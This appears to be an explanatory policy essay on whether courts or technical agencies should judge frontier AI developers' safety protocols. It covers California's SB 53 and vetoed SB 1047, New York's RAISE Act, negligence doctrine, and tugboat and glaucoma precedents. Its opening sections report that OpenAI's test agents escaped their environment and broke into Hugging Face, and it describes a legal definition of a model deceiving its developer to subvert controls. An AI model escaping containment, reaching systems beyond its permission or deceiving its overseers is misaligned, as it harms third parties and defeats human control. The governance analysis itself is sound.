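# Courts or specialist regulators as judges of whether frontier AI safety measures are adequate

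## What is being judged, and who could judge it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The large ones each write a safety protocol, a plan for finding and reducing severe risks from their models, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. American law has not settled who decides whether such a protocol was good enough. A judge or jury could decide after someone has been harmed, or a technical agency could decide beforehand, as agencies do for aircraft and medicines. Some recent bills would give part of the job to government-licensed private assessors.

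The question became practical in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

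OpenAI investigated itself and also brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, to assess how the agents had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood published 91 pages, on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. They looked at a short period ending on July 13 (Forlini gives July 7 as its first day, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local gives June 26). They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. The most detailed outside account of the incident therefore does not cover whether the safeguards were adequate.

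California did have a frontier AI law in force, SB 53, signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An official of that office told a legislative hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained why it might not. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. All of these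 elements must be present, and Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to show. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to provide little more than a date and a brief summary.

In the United States, no institution was responsible for judging whether OpenAI's safety measures were adequate. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that such an institution would have asked, and that nobody had a duty to answer: whether OpenAI had properly secured the test environment, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and how long the breach went unnoticed. They have also called for a federal investigator that could compel documents and testimony, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams, they observe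 that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and followed it with a subpoena. Duball describes the investigation alongside a wider inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware's Department of Justice also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A state attorney general can demand evidence and bring a suit, but only a court can rule on it. On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied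 that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of these matters.

### Compliance and adequacy

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were "insufficient to contain" the models. These two allegations are easy to confuse. The first concerns compliance, which is whether the developer does what its safety protocol says, while the second concerns adequacy, which is whether the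 protocol reduces the risk enough when followed to the letter.

A typical protocol names the capabilities of concern, sets a threshold for each, describes the tests that will show whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards that apply once it has. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back release until the results are in. An auditor can check compliance from records of whether the staff ran the test and waited for the results before release. Judging adequacy is harder because the auditor would need to know whether the test would have caught a dangerous model, whether the threshold is in the right place, and how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is only partly a technical matter. A developer may also comply with a plan that is too weak, or break a promise that was stricter than necessary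 without endangering anyone.

SB 53 is mostly a compliance law. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had violated it in releasing a coding model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than that a company adopt a voluntary plan of its own choosing, be honest about it, change it when needed and not break it. This slightly understates the Act, which lists topics a protocol must cover but sets no level of safety that the protocol must reach. The California Legislature backed these duties with a civil penalty that the Attorney General enforces. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where the Office of Emergency Services collects developers' reports, states that collective safety depends in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Collecting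 reports does not put the office in a position to decide whether developers have taken that care. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further.

### How a court reaches the question

A court would ordinarily rule on adequacy in a suit for negligence, the legal fault of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care means the precautions a sensible actor would have taken given what could be known at the time. Negligence is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, and it applies without an AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that frontier developers are already exposed to negligence liability. One of its hypothetical cases, written two years before the intrusion, involves a model that produces malicious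 software during a capability test. The software escapes the test environment and damages other people's machines. The paper concludes that the developer would plausibly be liable.

The injured party, the plaintiff, has to establish four things.

- **Duty.** The developer owed the plaintiff reasonable care. The judge decides this, and usually finds a duty towards anyone whom the activity foreseeably puts at risk of physical harm or property damage.
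- **Breach.** The developer took less than reasonable care. If the evidence leaves room for disagreement, the jury decides.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. A criminal who misuses a model may break the chain if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse.
- **Damages.** The plaintiff suffered a loss the law recognises. Many courts give little or nothing in negligence for purely financial loss, which could matter a good deal in a case about a computer intrusion.

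Courts assess the adequacy of safety measures when they decide whether a developer breached its duty of care. They look at statutes, expert opinion and industry standards. Failure to follow a safety standard that the rest of the industry follows is strong evidence of negligence. Following it helps the developer but does not settle the matter, because American courts measure conduct against reasonable practice, not merely common practice, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) stresses. The paper concludes that voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, written by the federal standards institute NIST, may already carry legal weight. If a developer broke its own protocol, the plaintiff will likewise offer that as evidence of carelessness, though a jury may still find that the conduct was reasonable.

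A lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. The developer usually asks the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it would not be liable even if every alleged fact were true. If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, and the court can enforce these demands. This is the great strength of a lawsuit as a way of finding out what happened, and it contrasts with the terms on which METR and Redwood worked. Each side then hires expert witnesses. The judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury decides whom to believe. To win, the plaintiff must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. The jury commonly gives no reasons for its verdict, which binds only the parties. Most viable claims settle before a verdict.

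California's suit against OpenAI, brought by Bonta, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. The state does not have to prove a particular injury in the way a private plaintiff suing for negligence must, but the weighing of harms and benefits is similar. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. A judge will decide the unfair-competition claim without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that such claims carry no right to one.

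### How an agency reaches it, and how courts check the agency

An agency gets its powers from a statute, in which the legislature tells it what to protect, sets a general standard, and gives it tools. The agency can write rules that turn "reasonable safety" into particular requirements, after publishing a draft and answering public comments. It can require a licence, forbidding an activity until the developer has satisfied it. It can inspect records and premises without waiting for an accident, and order a developer to stop a particular product or make a particular repair. It can enforce all of these powers with fines. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so no federal agency holds this full set of powers over frontier models.

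Courts return to the process when a company or a member of the public challenges what the agency did. Their task is then much narrower than in a negligence trial. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge checks that the agency's decision was reasoned and lawful, without deciding the technical question afresh. There is no jury, and the evidence is normally the record the agency had before it. The standard statement of this test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court held that the agency had failed to explain why it did not require airbags alone, an obvious alternative on its own evidence, and sent the matter back to the agency without determining how many lives airbags save.

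For forty years judges also deferred to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, under the doctrine of *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reading persuasive, and a legislature may still expressly leave a matter to the agency's discretion. *Loper Bright* did not end deference on technical findings.

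Suppose Congress told an agency to forbid the "deployment" of models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the agency applied the ban to a developer that was using an unreleased model only inside its own offices. The court would decide whether "deployment" covers internal use, but it would let the agency decide whether its tests show that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid, provided the agency explained its reasoning and addressed the evidence against it. A specialist regulator of AI could therefore settle most engineering disputes and still lose a case over the scope of its powers.

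### How much care is enough

A court and an agency both have to say at what point a further precaution stops being worth its cost. Judge Learned Hand put the negligence version into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss, care is lacking when someone omits a precaution for which

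B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges instruct them to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, and the formula is one interpretation of that standard.

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and guards against a loss of $50 billion. If it cuts the probability of the loss by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $50 million, and a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If it cuts the probability by 0.01 percentage points, it is worth $5 million, and leaving it out is reasonable. The break-even point is 0.04 percentage points. An expert could look up such figures for car crashes, but no comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Two competent and honest experts might well give estimates that differ by a factor of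 ten, and the verdict would then depend on which of them the decision-maker believes.

The same example shows a limit of liability that better experts would not fix. Suppose the firm can pay at most $10 billion before it is bankrupt. Even the larger cut in probability, 0.1 percentage points, then saves the firm only $10 million in expected damages. The precaution costs $20 million, so a firm that considers only its own finances skips it, although the law requires it and the firm knows a court would say so. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $20 billion at stake. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung make the general point that damages cannot motivate care against harms larger than a company's capitalisation. The nuclear industry has had a version of this problem since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for an accident at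 the insurance available to it but, as Kierans and colleagues note, does not limit the harm itself.

### Shavell's comparison

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits and regulation as general ways of getting people to take the right amount of care in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). He argued that the better choice depends on four things.

One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who has better information. A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them. Liability uses that knowledge by letting the firm choose its precautions and making it pay for harm afterwards. A regulator who misjudges the risk or the cost will set a standard that is too strict or too lax. On this factor, Shavell generally favoured liability, except for risks that a public body can study better than any single firm. Frontier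 AI developers likewise know far more about their models than governments do. But liability's advantage shrinks under a negligence rule, because the court must then decide what care was reasonable, and it has the same gaps in knowledge as a regulator.

The risk that an injurer cannot pay for the harm it causes, as with the $10 billion firm, favours regulation. So does the risk that the injurer will never be sued. Harm may be spread so thinly that no victim finds a claim worthwhile, appear so late that the evidence has gone, or be impossible to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

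The last consideration is administrative cost. Each lawsuit is expensive, but society pays for one only when harm has led to a claim, whereas a regulator has to oversee careful and careless firms alike. This favours liability, though less strongly for frontier AI than for motoring, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to oversee.

Shavell thought it best to use both liability and regulation where firms might be unable to pay or might escape suit and regulators are also poorly informed. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for frontier AI. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to supplement it afterwards. One of their reasons is not among Shavell's four, which assume that the regulator pursues the public interest.

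### Four tests

A body's suitability to judge safety measures depends partly on who could influence it and how. A public decision-maker is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to oversee. This can happen without bribery, since an agency may depend on companies for its information, or its staff may hope to work for them later. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that courts are harder to capture because there are so many of them in so many states, but concede that industries have long lobbied legislatures to rewrite tort law in their favour.

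Expertise is the more obvious test. It covers what the decision-maker knows, whether it can obtain the facts, and whether it can tell a good expert from a bad one. An agency can hire engineers and keep them for years, while a jury has to learn the subject anew in each case. But the jury may hear evidence that discovery forced a company to produce and that no agency ever saw.

Predictability is whether a developer can know, before anything goes wrong, what standard it will face, and whether another decision-maker with the same facts would reach the same result. Each of the fifty US states has its own tort law, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to diverge over AI misuse as they have over the liability of gun manufacturers. A published rule is easier to plan around, at least until the agency changes it or a court strikes it down.

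Safety measures can be judged ex ante, before harm occurs, or ex post, after it. A court acting ex post can examine an actual injury and the particular choices that led to it. It also knows the outcome, which the developer did not know when making those choices. OpenAI conceded in its own report, as Forlini relates, that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A negligence court would have to decide, perhaps several years later, what those signals should have meant to a careful company when they first appeared. A regulator acting ex ante has only forecasts and test results, but it decides while harm can still be prevented.

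## How California's SB 1047 moved the judgement from an agency to the courts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate AI models more powerful than any then in use. Over the next seven months, California's legislators moved most of the decision about whether a developer's safety protocol was good enough from a proposed state agency to the courts. In the early drafts, the agency would have written the standards, and the state could have penalised a developer that ignored them even if nobody had been harmed. The final version gave the courts four factors to weigh.

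### An agency to write the standards

The first draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to issue guidance, standards and best practices. Unless a developer could rule out hazardous capabilities in advance, it had to "implement all covered guidance" before it began training a model. Its safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties. The protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division added.

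The Division could not license a model or fine a company. It would have reviewed the certificates that developers filed each year and advised the Attorney General, who would have brought any lawsuit. A court would therefore have made the final decision even under this draft. But where the Division had issued detailed guidance, the court would mostly have decided whether the developer followed it, because the Division's specialists would already have judged which measures were adequate.

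The Attorney General could seek penalties for a violation even if it had hurt no one. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. But injunctions, including an order to delete the model, required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included an unusual provision requiring the Division to write model jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill. The Division would have submitted them to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts and could choose whether to adopt them. The Division would have had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had investigated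 the risks. Jurors would still have decided each case, with guidance from specialists if the Council adopted the instructions.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, describes amendments that placed the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division.

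### Anthropic's deterrence model

Anthropic (2024), one of the developers the bill was meant to govern, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23. It offered to support the bill if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model". Under its proposal, every company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not control what the protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or implement its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

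A court would judge the company after a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would consider the quality of the company's safety protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist's use of a laptop, which the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse.

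Anthropic wanted the Division eliminated, based partly on its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's protocol, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that if the people who wrote a protocol could not foresee how it would work, a state agency with no experience of building frontier models was unlikely to do better. It warned that the agency's rules might be useless or burdensome, and could lock in poor practices for years.

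It got roughly half of what it asked for. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the Division and moved three of its duties to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold that determined which models the bill covered, issuing safety guidance, and writing binding rules for auditors. Civil penalties would now apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought these amendments weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

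The Board, enlarged to nine seats, remained in the bill to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. It had seats for experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One seat went to a member of the AI industry, but nobody on the Board could hold a financial interest in a company it regulated. That ban would have given some protection against capture, though the officials who appointed the members could dismiss them at will. Developers only had to consider the agency's guidance, whereas the first draft required them to implement all of it.

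The amendments still left some judgements to be made before harm occurred. Starting in 2026, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. Several of those duties required reasonable care, so an auditor could hardly have checked them without judging whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The Attorney General could also still have asked a court for an injunction. The earlier draft had allowed such orders only if there was harm or an imminent threat. The amendments dropped that condition, leaving California's general rule that, as Calvin explained, the conduct must threaten irreparable injury. A judge might therefore have had to rule on a developer's safeguards before any catastrophe occurred.

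In a second letter, addressed to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) said it was still concerned about both of these provisions. It nevertheless thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

### The four factors

The enrolled bill, meaning the text that both houses passed, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer exercised reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

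1. How good the developer's protocol is.
2. How far the company "faithfully implemented and followed" it.
3. Whether the protocol and the way the company carried it out were "inferior, comparable, or superior" to what other companies with similarly powerful models had done.
4. The "quality and rigor" with which the company investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk that its model would cause critical harm.

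The list includes the protocol's quality, its implementation, how it compares with other protocols, and the developer's wider work on risk. All four resemble the matters that the Division was to consider when writing jury instructions, so the idea of judging a developer partly by its protocol predates Anthropic's letter. The August amendments changed the process so that courts would apply the factors without a specialist agency to explain them to a jury.

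Suppose a developer tests a model and finds it safe to release, and a group then uses it to make a biological weapon. On the first factor, the court would start with the protocol. The bill required it to describe the testing procedure, how the procedure accounted for later modifications of the model, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down. A judge can see whether any of these is missing. Deciding whether the test could have detected the danger is much harder, and each side would need experts in both biology and model testing.

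The bill did provide for some of the evidence a court would need. It required a developer to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, so the state's expert could, in principle, rerun a test and compare it with a better one that was available at the time. It also required a senior officer to give the Attorney General a yearly assessment of the risk that the protocol would be insufficient even if followed. The court could compare this assessment with what the company's engineers had been telling their managers.

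The second factor, implementation, is the kind of question most familiar to courts. A court would look at the annual audit reports, the dates of tests and release decisions, and the testimony of staff. The bill also protected employees who reported violations to the state. Skipping a biological test that the developer had committed to in its protocol would matter a great deal, while missing a deadline for an unrelated cybersecurity review would prove little about this attack. The April draft explicitly linked noncompliance to the harm by including the question of whether compliance might plausibly have avoided it. The enrolled version leaves the court to make that link.

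To compare a defendant with other developers, a court needs evidence from companies that are not parties to the case. Their protocols and audit reports would have been public, but with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. To learn how well a competitor carried out its biological testing, the parties would probably have to subpoena it, and the competitor would have good commercial reasons to resist. Only two or three other developers may have comparably powerful models, or none if the defendant was well ahead at release. A protocol that matches those of other developers may also be inadequate if all of them are weak. Courts have long faced this problem when defendants rely on industry custom.

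The last factor is how hard the developer tried to find the danger. The court would look at internal risk assessments, reports from people who had tried to make the model misbehave, and records of what managers did with the results. This evidence would let it distinguish a developer that investigated thoroughly and missed something from one that avoided looking. Thorough records may also help the other side by showing which warnings the developer received and dismissed, so its lawyers might prefer thinner ones. The factor partly offsets that incentive because poor documentation itself weighs against the developer.

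None of this settles how much weight a court should give each factor. Two courts could reasonably disagree about whether a developer whose staff carelessly followed an excellent protocol had taken more care than one whose staff followed a mediocre protocol to the letter. Guidance from the Government Operations Agency would have narrowed the disagreement, but developers would have learned how courts used the factors only as judgments accumulated.

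The four factors applied only to the duties in the bill, and only the Attorney General could sue for breach of those duties. Their reach was therefore narrower than Anthropic's comments about clarifying tort law might suggest. An injured person would have relied on California's general negligence statute, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill. A court hearing such a case could have used the four factors, but the bill did not require it to.

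### Acting too early or too late

The case for waiting is that little was known in 2024 about which precautions work. An agency's mistake would have bound every developer, while a company that chose badly could change its protocol the following month. The bill made some allowance for this. The April text required the Division to review its guidance at least every two years, and the enrolled bill called for new guidance annually, but even that is slow for a field in which developers release new models every few months. The state would have been more likely to lock in bad practice by prescribing particular tests than by imposing general duties, such as securing a model against theft.

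Courts avoid this danger by judging late, which is also the main objection to relying on them. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Most areas of negligence law have developed through a steady supply of modest accidents, and companies learn what courts expect from the cases that follow. A law aimed at mass casualties cannot rely on such a supply, so its first important judgment might come after the event it was meant to prevent, against a company unable to pay for the damage.

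Anthropic's point about expertise does not clearly favour courts either, because judges and jurors also lack first-hand experience of building frontier models. Its better argument is that a deterrence model leaves the technical choices to developers, who know most about the technology. But a developer will choose well only if it expects a court to tell good choices from bad ones. If the court cannot do that, a careful company may lose its case and a careless one may win, which weakens the incentive for both to take care.

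Some critics thought Anthropic's position contradicted its own warnings. In its second letter, the company predicted that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. They found it hard to see how a company could believe that and also oppose enforcement before harm occurred, or oppose an agency that would have helped the state understand what developers were doing. They also noted that Anthropic warned of cyber and biological misuse in this letter but did not mention models acting against their developers' wishes, a risk it had included in its July letter.

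The two views can be reconciled. Anthropic may have expected to have dangerous models before its smaller competitors did, and to contain them by itself. Or it may have thought a state agency too weak to deal with a threat to national security. The letter partly undercuts the second explanation, because it says that federal action might be best in theory but that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Anthropic also supported some early enforcement. It wanted the state to punish lies about safety protocols and to intervene against imminent catastrophe. But an official with no specialist staff would struggle to recognise an imminent catastrophe inside a company's laboratory.

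Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the August letter that detailed rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. This timing was the more awkward part of Anthropic's position, because he expected serious misuse to become possible in nearly the same period. By his shortest estimate, the time for such rules would have come in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the meantime, Amodei suggested other ways of rewarding effective precautions, including insurance and private regulators. Another California bill, SB 813, later developed the idea of private regulators into a system of licensed verifiers.

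### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises his main objection, which was that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by the risk of how people use them, so it would exempt a small model making dangerous decisions but impose heavy duties on a large one doing harmless work. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about where the technology was heading. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a reply his office published.

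These reasons have little to do with the choice between a court and an agency. If anything, Newsom's message counts against relying on courts alone, because he wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

SB 53 barely addressed whether developers' safety measures were adequate. Under the July draft, developers only had to describe whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee proposed annual audits starting in 2030 to check only whether each company was following its own protocol, but the Legislature dropped them before Newsom signed the law that September. The Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation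 if a large developer fails to publish its protocol, breaks it, makes certain false statements about risk, or does not report a critical safety incident.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties. The enrolled version based them on the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and it covered a newly trained model only if that price exceeded $100 million. The maximum penalty for any such model was therefore more than $10 million for a first violation and three times that for a repeat. After the Hugging Face intrusion, SB 1047 would also have entitled Attorney General Bonta to OpenAI's unredacted protocol and audit report on request, and he could have sought a penalty if a breach of the bill's duties had harmed Hugging Face's property. He would still have had to prove in court that OpenAI's precautions fell below reasonable care.

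New York came closer to letting courts judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued over a breach, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

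The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027 unless federal law displaces it first, requires developers to publish their protocols, follow them, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It sets no minimum level of safety for a protocol, but it creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. The office may develop the kind of expertise that the Frontier Model Division was supposed to have, but the Attorney General still has to go to court to penalise a developer for breaking the Act's main duties.

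Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. It is unclear whether its reporting duty, or California's, covers an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

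## Two cases in which courts found common practice inadequate

Long before SB 1047 raised the question for AI, American courts had to decide whether a whole industry's practice was too weak. The leading case concerned tugboats. Forty years later, a court in Washington State relied on it to find the common practice of eye doctors inadequate, though the evidence was much weaker than in the tugboat case.

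### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only harbour of refuge on the way to New York. A gale caught them the next day off Atlantic City, and each tug lost a barge.

Four other tugs with similar tows had set out the same afternoon, and all four had sheltered behind the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had heard weather reports by radio. The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but these belonged to the captains and did not work properly. One of the two captains admitted he would "quite likely" have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, and the other said he certainly would have.

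No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a radio. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), nevertheless held that the owner should have followed the custom and supplied working sets, because almost every other tug had one. One master had put the figure at 90 percent.

On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, agreed with the lower court that both the tugs and the barges had been unfit for the voyage, but he disagreed about the custom. In a passage that Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand counted the companies that supplied radios, not the tugs that happened to have one aboard, and found only one company. He still held the owner liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

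That principle goes further than the case needed. Hand added that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. Where some operators had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right. Hand also had unusually good evidence and did not have to predict whether an untried precaution would work. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the tugs that had heard the forecast were safe behind the breakwater when the storm broke.

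### A test for one patient in 25,000

Barbara Helling first saw the ophthalmologist Thomas Carey and his partner in 1959, for nearsightedness. She returned ten times between 1963 and 1968, and they blamed her contact lenses for her complaints. At the last visit, Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma. In her form of the disease, rising pressure destroys the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the damage is irreversible. Helling was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

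Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Carey testified that about one person in 25,000 in that age group had glaucoma, compared with 2 or 3 percent of older people. The jury found for the doctors, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

Washington's Supreme Court reversed it. Justice Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, quoted Hand's opinion and held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury to decide only the damages. He reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, so the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40. Hunter overrode both the profession's practice and a jury's verdict without evidence that any ophthalmologists routinely tested younger patients, whereas Hand could point to other operators who already used radios.

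He also wrote that the test left "no doubt" that a doctor would detect the evidence of glaucoma. Justice Robert Utter, who agreed with the result, acknowledged that a high reading only shows that the patient needs more tests. *Helling* depends heavily on how many healthy patients would get a high reading.

The usual cut-off for a high reading is an eye pressure of 21 millimetres of mercury. According to *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981), an average of 5 percent of people aged 40 to 44 are above it, and the share rises with age. For patients under 40, 2 percent is a plausible guess. At that rate, doctors who test 25,000 of these patients will get about 500 high readings, at most one of them from a patient with glaucoma. At 5 percent, they will get 1,250 high readings.

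The test also misses cases, because many people with glaucoma have normal pressure when a doctor measures it. In the Baltimore Eye Survey of people aged 40 and over, a single reading above 21 identified only about half of those with the disease. If the same is true of younger patients, doctors would have to test 50,000 people to find one case, and would alarm 1,000 to 2,500 healthy people.

If, for illustration, the pressure test cost $5 and the follow-up examination $50, finding one case would cost $250,000 in pressure tests and another $50,000 to $125,000 in follow-up. This estimate leaves out patients' worry and the treatment that some healthy patients would receive, and it covers only one round of testing. Utter put the time between detectable pressure and permanent damage at five to ten years, so doctors would have to repeat the test every few years, and later rounds would find only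 new cases.

A court might still think $300,000 or more a fair price for saving a young woman's sight, and the ruling might even satisfy the Hand formula. But Hunter did not make that calculation. He compared the price of one test with the loss of one patient's sight, although a doctor who does not know which patient is ill has to test them all. This mistake is easy to make in hindsight, because by the time of a trial everyone knows which patient was ill.

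He could have chosen a narrower ground. The profession's own standard required doctors to test a patient whose complaints suggested glaucoma, and Helling had complained for years. A ruling on those facts would not have applied to healthy patients, though the court would still have had to explain why it was setting aside the jury's verdict.

### After *Helling*

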